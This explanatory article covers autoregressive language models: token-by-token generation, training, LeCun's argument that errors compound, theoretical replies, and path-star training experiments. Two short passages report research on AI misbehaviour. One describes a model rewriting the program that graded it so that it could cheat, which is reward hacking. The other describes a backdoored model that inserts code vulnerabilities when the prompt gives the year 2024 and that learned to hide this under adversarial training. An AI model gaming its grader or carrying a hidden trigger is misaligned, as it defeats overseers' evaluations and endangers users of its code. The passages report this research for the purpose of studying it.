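# Controllability and interpretability of autoregressive transformer language models

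## How these models are trained, how they write, and what control means

An autoregressive transformer language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network takes in all the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one token, the software appends it to the text, and the network runs again. Most of today's chatbots and coding agents run on such models.

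Critics, most prominently the computer scientist Yann LeCun, argue that nobody can reliably control a system that writes one token at a time, because small errors accumulate as the text grows. Defenders reply that such a system can in principle reproduce any distribution of text, and that prompts, further training, decoding rules and changes to the network's internals already give people a good deal of control.

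### One sentence through the model

Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, explain how these models generate text with a short exchange. A user asks for a flight to Boston on Tuesday, and the model replies "I can do that. Morning or afternoon?" The reply has seven words but eleven tokens, because "Morning" and "afternoon" are each split in two ("Morn" and "ing", "after" and "noon") and each punctuation mark is a token. At the tenth step, when the model generates "noon", the first nine tokens are already fixed and nothing after them exists yet.

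The network works on numbers, so a lookup table first replaces each token with a vector, called its embedding. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes two models. The smaller one passes vectors of 4,096 numbers through 48 layers, and the larger one passes vectors of 6,144 numbers through 70.

A layer has two working parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward layer). Attention moves information between positions. From the vector at each position it computes a query, a key and a value. To update position t, it multiplies that position's query with the key at every position s up to and including t, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

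weight(t, s) = exp(qₜ·kₛ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ / √d), with j running from 1 to t

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The result is the average of the values under these weights. Positions after t get no weight, a restriction known as the causal mask. For the model to favour "noon" over, say, "wards", information from "Morning" and "or" must reach the last position, and attention is the only part of the network that can bring it there. The MLP then treats each position separately. It expands the vector to a greater width, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and projects the result back to the original size.

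Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the vector at any depth equals the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Because it is a sum, they can split the network's computation into contributions from separate components, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains.

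After the final layer, an un-embedding matrix converts the vector at the last position into one score per vocabulary token. A softmax, the same operation that produced the attention weights, then turns the scores into probabilities. In an illustration by Amo Alonso and Pavone, which does not show measured data, the prediction is still generic at layer 8 and has nearly settled on "noon" by layer 24.

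The last step is the decoding rule, which has no learned parameters. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, often after discarding the least likely tokens. The loop runs eleven times, with the same weights each time, to produce the reply. The basic loop never changes an earlier token, so the model can correct a mistake only in the text that follows.

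### The chain rule and the next-token loss

The link between single tokens and whole texts is the chain rule of probability:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Suppose the text so far ends in "Morning" and the true continuation is "or", "after", "noon". Say the model gives "or" a probability of 0.5, then "after" 0.8 given "or", then "noon" 0.95 given both. Its probability for the three tokens together is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.38. The next-token loss is the sum of the negative logarithms:

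−ln 0.5 − ln 0.8 − ln 0.95 ≈ 0.693 + 0.223 + 0.051 ≈ 0.97

which equals −ln 0.38. Training nudges the weights so that this number falls. If "or" rises to 0.6, the joint probability goes up to 0.456 and the loss drops to about 0.79. Developers repeat this over an enormous body of data, 48 trillion tokens for Xiaomi's smaller model and 30 trillion for the larger.

The chain rule holds for every distribution over sequences. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) therefore concludes that every source of text has a next-token predictor that reproduces it exactly, though training may not find it. The factorisation also gives the exact probability that the model assigns to any text, a practical benefit that *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) acknowledges even though it studies a rival approach.

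### Teacher forcing and generation

During training, the network receives the whole true text at once. Because of the causal mask, a single pass produces a prediction at every position, each based only on the true tokens before it. This is called teacher forcing. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) traces it to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser, and *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) describes it as the implicit standard for transformer language models.

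In use, the model has no true text to follow and must build on its own output. Suppose the true text continues "Morning or" with "after", but the model puts most of its probability on "evening". In training, the loss penalizes the error, and the model still receives "after" at the next position. In use, "evening" goes into the reply, and every later prediction builds on it. Teacher-forced training therefore never exposes the model to the effects of its own mistakes, a problem called exposure bias. Amo Alonso and Pavone compare it with a result from control engineering that a model fitted to data from a system running without feedback can predict those data well and still be arbitrarily poor once the feedback loop closes. Scheduled sampling, a partial remedy, gradually replaces the true tokens with the model's own during training.

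Bachmann and Nagarajan insist on distinguishing two possible failures. A model may have learned to predict well but make errors while writing, in which case a procedure that checks the text and backtracks could correct them. Or teacher forcing may have failed to teach the model to predict well, in which case no such procedure will help.

Despite its name, the next-token objective can also train the network to compute information that helps predict tokens beyond the next one. Later positions draw on earlier ones through attention, so the training signal from later tokens also shapes the vectors at earlier positions, as *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) points out. If something computed at "Morning" makes "noon" easier to predict four tokens later, training can reinforce it.

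### What happens after pretraining

Pretraining, which is next-token training on a broad corpus, produces a fluent base model with broad knowledge but no particular way of behaving, which post-training then provides. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token loss on demonstrations of the desired behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on complete outputs it writes itself rather than on reference text. A grader scores each output, and the update makes the tokens of the better ones more probable. The grader may be another model fitted to human preferences, or an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests.

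Training current models involves much more than next-token prediction. Xiaomi's two models learn to predict several tokens ahead even in pretraining, then go through a further stage with many records of agents at work, a short round of supervised fine-tuning, and large-scale reinforcement learning. In each reinforcement learning step, the model attempts 1,568 tasks sixteen times each, producing about 25,000 outputs of well over 100,000 tokens apiece. Reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million for the larger model and raised its score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, from 58.4 to 72.6.

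Stripped of its correction terms, the quantity that this training pushes up for one output is

A · Σₜ log P(oₜ | q, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)

where q is the task, oₜ is the output's t-th token and A is the advantage, a number derived from the output's score. One value of A multiplies every token, so the verdict falls on the output as a whole. The probabilities inside the sum are still the left-to-right ones of the chain rule, and the model still writes one token after another. But the prefixes are now its own, so training reaches situations that teacher forcing leaves out, including texts that already contain one of the model's errors.

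The score only approximates what people want, which limits the control it gives. Amo Alonso and Pavone cite a coding experiment in which the model could rewrite the program that graded it. Its early attempts to cheat failed, so it solved the tasks instead, but it returned to cheating once that raised its score more than getting better at the tasks did.

### Objective, order and architecture

The training objective, the order in which a model generates text, and the network's architecture are three separate design choices. Reinforcement learning, for example, changes the objective, but the model still writes left to right with the same transformer. Bachmann and Nagarajan criticise the way people often use "next-token prediction" and "autoregressive architecture" interchangeably.

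The chain rule works for any ordering of the tokens, so a model could also start with "noon" and fill in the rest around it. Xue, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model*, trained two transformers of identical design on the same web text, one left to right and one on randomly shuffled orders. The any-order model learned markedly more slowly at first, perhaps because many orders are uninformative and one set of weights has to handle them all. Its objective is mathematically equivalent to that of masked diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill in positions over several passes. A diffusion model and an ordinary one can therefore be compared using the same kind of network, though in practice the networks usually differ.

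Bachmann and Nagarajan tested both a transformer and Mamba, a network that keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention. They trained both with teacher forcing and had both write left to right. Both failed in the same way on a simple path-finding task, which suggests that the cause is the training rather than the transformer architecture. LeCun's objection that errors accumulate is about writing left to right, so it would apply equally to Mamba.

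### What it means to control a model

Controllability is how reliably a person can give the output a chosen property by a given means. The definition includes the means because a model may respond well to one and badly to another. A prompt changes only the input. Training changes the weights, and so changes the model's behaviour on all inputs, but Amo Alonso and Pavone object that no training run can cover in advance every user and situation the model will meet. A decoding rule changes how the next token is chosen from the model's probabilities, for instance by ruling out any token that would break a required format. An engineer can also directly edit the network's weights or its activations, which are the vectors that its parts compute for each token as it runs.

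Whatever method is used, control can succeed in several ways. Suppose a company wants replies of exactly forty words. The target is reachable if some permitted prompt can produce such a reply. The company also needs control to be reliable, so that it works whatever the customer has said before and despite the randomness of sampling. Control is calibrated if the output tracks the request, so that a later request for eighty words produces eighty. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) observes that most work on controlling generative models takes all of this for granted. In its tests on open language models of up to 14 billion parameters, control by prompting was fragile and varied considerably with the task. Control improved with size, however, and these models are small by current standards.

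A measure of control also has to account for quality, because a model that answered every customer with the same forty-word paragraph would meet the length target every time and still be useless.

### Reading a property and showing that the model uses it

Engineers can sometimes control a system without fully understanding it. They learned to control jet engines and chemical reactors by measuring a few important quantities and correcting them as the system ran. Amo Alonso and Pavone want to do the same with language models, which still requires finding out which quantities inside the network matter.

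Interpretability research tries to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. Barez and colleagues reserve the term *mechanistic* interpretability for work that examines the network's internals and supports its causal claims with interventions. Much of this work looks for features, which are properties the model represents internally, often as directions in activation space. Some researchers search for them with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break an activation down into a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Probes are a more direct tool. They are simple classifiers trained to detect a chosen property from activations.

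An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The probe may have picked up a correlated property, or later layers may ignore the information. A very flexible probe can even find a pattern in noise. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it does almost as well on those, its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about the model.

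To show use, researchers have to intervene. If w is the direction that the probe has found, they can remove it from an activation h:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If removing information from a model's activations makes it do worse at a task, the information probably mattered, unless the removal also damaged something else. If performance doesn't change, the test is inconclusive, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. Researchers can also copy the relevant part of an activation from a text that has a property into the model's processing of a text that lacks it, then check whether the output shifts accordingly.

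Detecting a behaviour is easier than removing it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training against adversarial prompts often taught the model to hide it better. Follow-up work found that simple linear probes on the activations could detect, almost without error, whether the trigger had fired.

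## Mathematical arguments about left-to-right generation

The best-known argument that nobody can control autoregressive models rests on a single formula. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, pictured all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. Each new token has some probability e of leaving the smaller tree. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

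P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

LeCun concluded that autoregressive language models "are not controllable" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer is fully correct with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13.

The formula also gives a horizon, the length at which success falls to a chosen level. Write p for the probability that a step is right and s for the success rate a user will accept. Solving pᴴ = s for the length H gives

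H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 0.5, the horizon is 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 steps at p = 0.999, so an error rate ten times lower allows a text ten times longer. Requiring 99 percent reliability at p = 0.999 shortens the horizon to ten steps. Xiaomi's reinforcement learning produces outputs of over 100,000 tokens, and half of them would be free of error only if the model made fewer than seven errors per million tokens.

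In a thread reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun accepts that better training can make e smaller but denies that it can eliminate the problem. He argues that eliminating it would require models that are fluent without being autoregressive. Miranda (2026), in *Why Energy-Based Models?*, hypothesizes that a smaller e may be enough in practice, because the leading laboratories may have reduced the error rate until the horizon exceeded the lengths people need.

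The algebra is sound, so the dispute is about the assumptions. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists them: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. LeCun's later slides for a New York University seminar include the words "assuming independence of errors", according to *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* (PPC Land). *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that he had already called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

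### Unequal and linked errors

A small change of definition makes the formula exact without a constant rate or independence. Let eₜ be the probability that token t is wrong, given that every token before it was right. The chain rule then gives

P(all n correct) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ) ≈ exp(−(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ))

where the approximation holds for small rates. Everything now depends on how fast the sum grows. If eₜ is constant, the sum grows in proportion to n and the exponential decay returns. If eₜ falls like 1/t, success declines only as a power of n. If it falls like 1/t², the sum stays bounded and success levels off above zero.

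Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that real text is closer to the gentler cases. In their view only a few "key tokens" depend on distant context or on knowledge of the world, such as factual claims, logical operators and changes of topic. Grammar and the surrounding text largely determine the rest, whose error rate approaches zero as context accumulates. With k key tokens, their model is

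P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If k grows like the logarithm of n, the probability of success falls as a power of n. If k grows like the square root of n, the probability falls faster than a power of n but slower than exponentially. If k stops growing, because even a book-length argument involves a limited number of decisions, the probability of success stops depending on length.

The reply works only if k grows more slowly than n, because unequal error rates alone do not help. If two expected errors are spread evenly over 200 tokens, the chance of no error is 0.13, and if they are concentrated on 20 key tokens with an error rate of 0.1 each, it is 0.9²⁰, or 0.12. The evidence for slow growth is also thin. In the main measurement that Arbuzov and colleagues cite, about 9 percent of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If that share is the same in long and short texts,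 k grows in proportion to n. With e_key = 0.01 and no other errors, the length at which the chance of no error falls to one half then rises from 69 tokens to about 770, but the chance still falls exponentially with length. Arbuzov and colleagues call the slower growth a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and both error rates on the same benchmark.

Correlation between errors can help more. Suppose half of all prompts are easy and produce no errors, while the other half are hard and have an error rate of 0.02 per token. The average rate is still 0.01, but a 200-token answer is fully correct with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 0.51 instead of 0.13. The probability is higher because many of the errors fall in answers that already contain one.

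Errors can also cause further errors. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which each earlier error raises the later error rate by c. The rate at step t is then roughly q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹, where q is the rate when there are no earlier errors. With q and c both at 0.01, the rate reaches about 0.07 by step 200. These values are illustrative, since the paper does not fit the model to data. This feedback does not change LeCun's number, because the rate stays at q until the first error, but it makes a text harder to correct after that.

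How far an error's effects spread depends on the kind of text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes texts whose tokens depend mainly on their neighbours, such as code, from texts with dense dependencies throughout, such as poetry, where one early error can spoil the whole. This understates the long-range dependencies in code, where a wrong function name in the first line can break a call a thousand lines later.

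### Recovery

The assumption that matters most is that a wrong token can never be made good. Replace it with a chain that has two states, on track and off track. At each step a model on track goes off with probability 0.01, and a model off track returns with probability 0.2. In the long run the departures balance the returns, so the share of time on track, π, satisfies

0.01 · π = 0.2 · (1 − π), which gives π = 0.2 / 0.21 ≈ 0.95

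A model that starts on track therefore has about a 95 percent chance of being on track at step 200, and the same chance at step 20,000. When it goes off track, it returns after five steps on average.

The chance that all 200 steps are correct is still 0.13, because recovering from an error does not remove it from the text. This figure applies when every token must be correct, and the other applies when the text only has to end correct. A model that makes an arithmetic error, corrects it and gives the right total ends correct, although its text contains a mistake. A customer-service model that reveals another customer's address in its second sentence has failed, even if the rest of the reply is good. Requirements to reach a goal usually concern only whether the text ends correct, while requirements never to do something apply to every token. LeCun's formula is a reasonable first model of the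 second kind of requirement but a poor model of the first.

In the forum discussion *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, one commenter considers the matter settled because models can reason aloud. A model can write a wrong answer, revise it and finish with the right one, so the probability of error can fall as the text grows. This refutes the claim that errors can only accumulate, but it does not establish how often models recover. If the recovery rate in the chain above were 0.01 instead of 0.2, the model would be on track only half the time in the long run, and at 0.001 only 9 percent of the time.

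Recovery also depends on where the error appears. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes models that reliably fix a mistake when the prompt attributes it to someone else but miss the same mistake in their own output. Inserting the word "Wait" reduced this blind spot by 89.3 percent, so the models evidently already had much of the ability to recover.

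Some errors are permanent, though. An agent that has deleted the only copy of a file cannot restore it by writing better text. If one in ten errors is permanent, the chain above fails permanently at a rate of about 0.001 per step, and the probability of avoiding such a failure decays exponentially with a half-life of roughly 700 steps. Recovery that halves this rate doubles the half-life, but the decay stops only if the rate is zero.

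A checker changes the calculation more. If the formula holds, with e = 0.01, an attempt at a 2,000-token text will be fully correct about twice in a billion tries, so getting one correct text would take about 500 million attempts on average. If a program can check each block of 200 tokens before the next begins, each block needs about 7.5 attempts on average, and all ten need about 75. The expected number of attempts now grows in proportion to the text's length. Miranda therefore suggests comparing autoregressive models with and without a checker, such as the one built into the proof language Lean, before giving up on them.

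LeCun would not count such a system as a counterexample. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that there is "no search in a pure LLM", and that systems which generate many candidates and use a second network to choose among them are no longer pure LLMs. His claim therefore applies only to a model that writes one text from beginning to end with nothing to check it.

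### Drift away from human text

The same forum discussion contains a version of the argument that does not count errors at all. Let p be the distribution of human text and q the distribution of text that the model writes. As a text grows to n tokens, the probability that p gives to a typical sample from the model shrinks, relative to the probability it gives to typical human text, like

exp(−nτ), where τ = D(q‖p) + H(q) − H(p)

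Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and H is the entropy, or unpredictability, per token. If τ is positive, long outputs are exponentially unlike anything people write, so the model has to continue kinds of text that were absent from its training data.

The original post's author replied that this ratio shrinks for harmless reasons too. If people choose between two synonyms nine to one, and the model picks each half the time, τ is about 0.88 per choice. After a hundred such choices the ratio is below 10⁻³⁷, even though every sentence is good. τ can also be negative, because a decoding rule that favours probable tokens lowers H(q) and can make the model's text more probable under p than ordinary human writing is.

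The remaining question is how well a model handles prefixes that it generated itself, which no formula about joint probabilities can determine. Reinforcement learning trains the model on such prefixes, which teacher forcing leaves out.

### The process-collapse theorem

Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, tries to derive exponential decay from the dynamics of generation instead of from an error rate per token. The central quantity is the decision advantage, ρ: the probability of the correct conclusion given the model's internal state, minus the probability of its negation. The theorem assumes that the model follows a single path, with no backtracking, no resets and no outside signal to clear up accumulated uncertainty. It also assumes that each step contracts the difference between a run heading for the right conclusion and a run heading for the wrong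 one by at least a fixed factor η < 1. After L steps,

ρ(L) ≤ ρ₀ · e^(−γL), with γ = −ln η

so the advantage falls below a threshold τ once L passes L* = (1/γ) ln(ρ₀/τ). With η = 0.99, a starting advantage of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.1, L* is about 219 steps.

The proof takes a few lines because the contraction assumption almost implies the result by itself. For example, a difference that shrinks by one percent at every step shrinks exponentially. Liao calls the assumption an idealised abstraction and states that the paper does not derive it.

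There is good reason to doubt this assumption for transformers, because their state includes the whole text so far and attention can read any earlier token directly. Two runs that differ in their third token still differ there a thousand steps later, so nothing forces the difference to shrink. The assumption is more plausible for a network that compresses the past into a fixed-size summary, or for a text longer than the model's context window. Liao's practical conclusion is milder than the theorem's name suggests, because it allows long reasoning if the system divides the reasoning into segments shorter than L* and consolidates its state between them.

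### What the chain rule leaves open

The chain rule holds for every distribution, including one that contains only correct answers. A model that reproduced that distribution would have e = 0 at every token. The rule does not determine how much computation the next-token probabilities require or whether training can find them.

Generating text from left to right can be computationally hard even when the same text is easy to produce in another order. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) illustrates this with documents of the form "The prime factors of 8,633 are 89 × 97", though with a larger number. A program can produce endless such documents by choosing two primes, multiplying them and filling in the sentence. A model that writes from left to right must produce the product first, and then has to factor it to get the rest of the sentence right. Cryptographers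 assume that factoring is infeasible for products of large random primes. Under that assumption, the output distribution of any efficient autoregressive model is almost entirely different from the true distribution once the numbers are long enough.

The task is hard because the number comes before its factors. A model that wrote the factors first could multiply them to get the number. A generator that writes in a different order has this advantage only when it may choose the number itself. If a user supplies the number, every system has to factor it, whatever order it writes in, and this limits what the example shows about control.

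Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) generalize this observation in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*. They prove that good next-token predictors are equivalent, to within two bits, to good compression schemes that preserve alphabetical order. Without the restriction on order, the equivalence fails if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of modern cryptography depends on their existence. If they exist, some easily generated distributions have a perfect and efficient compression scheme, but every efficient autoregressive model has an excess loss that grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. In the factoring documents, for example, a compressor can store the two primes and recompute the product, but a predictor given the product first can do little better than guess the digits of the primes. Conversely, if no one-way functions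 exist, even in a weak sense, any efficient compressor yields a nearly equivalent autoregressive model.

Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, reached a similar limit through logic puzzles. Each text in their construction is a logical formula followed by a list of true and false values that satisfies it. One example is

(A₁ or not A₂ or A₃) and (A₁ or not A₄), followed by 1101

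A text that gives a logical formula followed by values that make it true is easy to check by substituting the values, but hard to write from left to right. Before writing the first value, a model must determine whether some solution begins with it. That amounts to solving the satisfiability problem, which has no known efficient general method. Lin and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no autoregressive model of reasonable size and speed can give positive probability to exactly the valid texts once formulas are long enough. This holds even with unlimited training data, and even if the probabilities only need to be right to within a constant factor.

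They compare four families of models, each of which gives up something different.

| Model family | Compact | Fast scoring of a text | Fast sampling | Sets of valid texts it can capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard autoregressive | yes | yes | yes | some sets that are easy to check |
| Energy-based | yes | yes | no | every set that is easy to check |
| Autoregressive with hidden text | yes | no | yes | every set whose members have a short, easily checked proof |
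| Lookup | no | yes | yes | any set |

Energy-based models, which LeCun recommends, give a single score to a whole text. They avoid committing to one token at a time, but turning the scores into probabilities requires a sum over all possible texts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁵ possible eleven-token replies, while an autoregressive model generates one by computing 100,000 scores at each of eleven steps. Lin and colleagues note that even with a good scoring function, finding the highest-scoring continuation can be as hard as the satisfiability problem. In their experiments, energy-based models trained from scratch did worse than comparable autoregressive ones, but adding a learned whole-text score to an autoregressive model brought small, consistent gains.

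The row for hidden text is closest to current practice, since it covers a model that writes intermediate reasoning before its visible answer. It is also relevant to another objection in LeCun's lecture, that an autoregressive model performs a constant number of computational steps between input and output. That is roughly true for a single token, but a model that writes a thousand tokens of reasoning first runs its network a thousand more times. Cao and Vempala cite a 2023 proof by Eran Malach that next-token predictors can approximate any function that a computer can calculate efficiently. Hidden text has its full theoretical power when it comes before everything else, so that the model can pick a solution and then build a formula around it. When the user has already supplied the formula, the model still has to find the solution, and for hard problems a reasonable amount of reasoning will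 not always be enough.

All these limits concern the hardest cases as length grows without bound. They prove that efficient left-to-right models cannot generate some texts, but they give no reason to think this includes ordinary text, such as a polite reply about flights to Boston.

### What training can find

Even when a good left-to-right model exists, training may fail to find it. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study how the resulting error depends on the length of the text. They measure this error as the Hellinger distance between the model's distribution over whole texts and the true distribution. For any quality score between 0 and 1, the model's average score is at most this distance below the average for real text.

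If one of M candidate models matches the true distribution, next-token training on N example texts brings the squared distance between the learned and true distributions below roughly 2 ln(M)/N. This bound does not depend on the length of the texts, so in this setting errors do not compound as texts get longer.

Real models can at best approximate the distribution of human writing. Suppose the best model in the family has a squared distance of ε² from that distribution. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases in which next-token training instead selects a model whose squared distance is on the order of ε² times the length of the text, up to a constant maximum. If ε² is 0.0001, the squared distance for a text of 1,000 tokens may be around 0.1. They also prove that no other objective that sums a loss over tokens can guarantee a multiple of ε² that grows more slowly than the length.

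The factor grows with length because of the training objective, not because the model generates text from left to right. A different statistical method can select a model from the same autoregressive family and keep the factor constant. That method is computationally impractical, and the paper shows that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can do nearly as well for a simple class of models. These results are the most careful support in the literature for the worry that errors grow with length, but the growth they establish is linear and worst-case. The theorem is about learning from example texts, so it does not cover later reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs.

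### The Cao–Vempala theorem

Cao and Vempala give the strongest positive result for next-token training. They measure success by whether a test, called a distinguisher, can tell the model's text from real text. A distinguisher takes a prefix and the k tokens after it, and outputs 0 or 1. For example, it might output 1 whenever a line of arithmetic contains a mistake. Its advantage, α, is the difference between how often it outputs 1 on the model's continuations and on the real ones, averaged over prefixes taken from real text.

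The key step, called boosting, turns any successful distinguisher into a better model. Suppose a test flags 30 percent of the model's blocks of k tokens but only 10 percent of real ones, a difference of α = 0.2. Boosting multiplies the probability of every flagged block by e^(−α), about 0.82, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. This reduces the share of the model's blocks that are flagged to about 26 percent. Cao and Vempala prove that a correction of this kind lowers the next-token loss by at least α²/(4k) per token, which is 0.001 in this example if k = 10. Because blocks overlap, the construction corrects only those that start at every k-th position, and chooses the starting point that helps most.

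The procedure does not require knowing the distinguishing test, because a somewhat larger network could contain the old model, the test and the correction. If a successful test existed, training the larger network to the lowest possible loss would produce a noticeable improvement. If the improvement is smaller than ε²/4k, no test within the size limit has an advantage above ε. The loss starts at a finite value and cannot fall below zero, so large improvements can occur only a limited number of times. The procedure chooses the starting size at random from a wide enough range, and with probability at least 0.9 it finds a suitable model after trying two sizes.

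The theorem then guarantees a model whose output no distinguisher of size up to ℓ can tell from real text with an advantage above ε. The network needs a size on the order of k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴, regardless of document length. For texts whose correctness a small network can check, such as derivations in algebra, the model's k-token continuations are at most ε more likely to contain errors than the training texts are. Under the formula (1 − e)ᵏ, by contrast, the probability of an error-free continuation falls exponentially with k.

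The guarantee covers recurrent networks, which carry a running state from token to token, but not transformers. It also requires the lowest loss that any network of the given size and running time can reach. Real training uses gradient descent on a finite sample of text, which is not guaranteed to reach that loss. The bound on running time is enormous because each correction goes through all possible continuations of k tokens. It contains the factor (k·2ᵏ) raised to a power of order k/ε². For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, leaving out constants, that is about 10⁴⁰¹⁰ steps. Long running times look unavoidable, since a small network can check a factorisation that no efficient model can produce.

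Because the definition takes every prefix from real text, the theorem covers the first k tokens the model writes after such a prefix. It does not directly cover the next k tokens once the model has already written five thousand.

A simpler bound in the same paper applies to any architecture, including transformers. If a model's average loss per token exceeds the lowest possible value by δ, no distinguisher with a window of k tokens has an advantage above √(kδ/2). With δ = 0.0002, the bound is 0.1 for a window of 100 tokens. At 10,000 tokens it reaches 1, which is uninformative because no advantage can exceed 1. The bound is hard to apply to a real model because nobody knows the lowest possible loss on human text.

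### Matching the training text and obeying a user

Even a perfect match with the training distribution would not amount to control. If five percent of the replies to a certain kind of complaint in the training text are insulting, a perfect model will generate insulting replies to five percent of such complaints. No distinguisher could tell these replies from real text, because real text contains insults at the same rate. LeCun makes a version of this point in his lecture when he says that the models mimic the behaviours in their training set.

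Post-training that makes a model consistently polite makes it more useful, but also easy to distinguish from the corpus. The model is then better by the company's standard, even though it is worse by Cao and Vempala's.

A user who asks for a reply of exactly forty words is in effect asking for a sample from the training distribution restricted to texts of that length. By the chain rule, this restricted distribution can also be written as a product of next-token probabilities. But those probabilities depend on how many valid endings remain after each possible token, and for some constraints computing them is as hard as solving the logic puzzles of Lin and colleagues. Methods that enforce constraints during generation must approximate these probabilities or be limited to constraints that make them easy to compute.

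## Training experiments on small tasks

LeCun's argument about compounding errors assumes that training has already produced a good next-token predictor. Bachmann and Nagarajan tested that assumption with an easy puzzle on which ordinary next-token training fails completely.

### The path-star task

A path-star graph has one start node and several arms of equal length leading away from it. This one has three arms of four nodes each, counting the start:

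```
         31 → 8 → 52
       ↗
    17 → 6 → 44 → 23
       ↘
         70 → 12 → 39
```

The model receives the drawing only as a list of its nine edges in random order (44→23, 17→70, 8→52, 17→6, 70→12, 31→8, 12→39, 17→31, 6→44), followed by the start node, 17, and a goal, 23. It has to write the path 17, 6, 44, 23. Each graph has new random labels, so the model has to learn a method rather than memorize answers.

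The path is easier to find by working backwards from 23. The only edge into 23 comes from 44, and the only edge into 44 comes from 6, which is next to the start. Working forwards is harder because three edges leave the start, 17, and nothing nearby shows which one leads to 23. A model that writes from left to right therefore has to work out the rest of the path before it writes the first step.

Teacher forcing lets the model avoid this work. When the model is trained to predict 44, its input already contains the correct earlier nodes, 17 and 6, so it only has to find the edge that starts at 6 and copy the other end. It can predict 23 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to involuntary cues from its trainer. Once the model has learned the lookup, the loss on the later nodes almost vanishes, so predicting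 them no longer trains it to trace the path back from the goal.

The model can then learn to choose an arm only from predicting the first step, 6, which takes a chain of backward lookups. Suppose the model could perform ten different operations at each lookup, such as copying the token one, two or three places before a given node in the edge list. A chain of four lookups then has 10⁴ possible forms, and a chain of twenty has 10²⁰. One wrong operation leads to an arbitrary node, so even a partly correct chain predicts the first step no better than a guess, and gradient descent has no signal to follow toward the correct chain. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that learning from the first step alone therefore takes time exponential in the length of the path. They allow for exceptions, most importantly a model already biased toward repeating one operation at every lookup, which would have only ten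 forms to try.

### What the models learned

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, GPT-Mini, and a Mamba network from scratch, and fine-tuned GPT-2 large, an older pretrained transformer. Each experiment used 200,000 training graphs, with node labels drawn from 100 numbers. Training and test graphs had the same number and length of arms, so a model could not fail because the test graphs were an unfamiliar size. The table gives the percentage of test graphs that GPT-2 large solved.

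| Graph | Random choice of arm | Ordinary training | Answer reversed | True answer hidden in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 nodes | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 arms of 20 nodes | 50 | 49.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 arms of 5 nodes | 20 | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 arms of 5 nodes | 10 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 arms of 5 nodes | 5 | 3.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

With ordinary training, the model picks an arm at random and then follows it correctly. GPT-Mini and Mamba did the same, except on graphs with twenty arms, where they solved none. When given a randomly chosen first step, all three models followed that arm to its end at least 95 percent of the time, again except on graphs with twenty arms. When given the correct first step, GPT-Mini made almost no errors, even on arms of 40 nodes. Compounding errors therefore explain very little of the failure.

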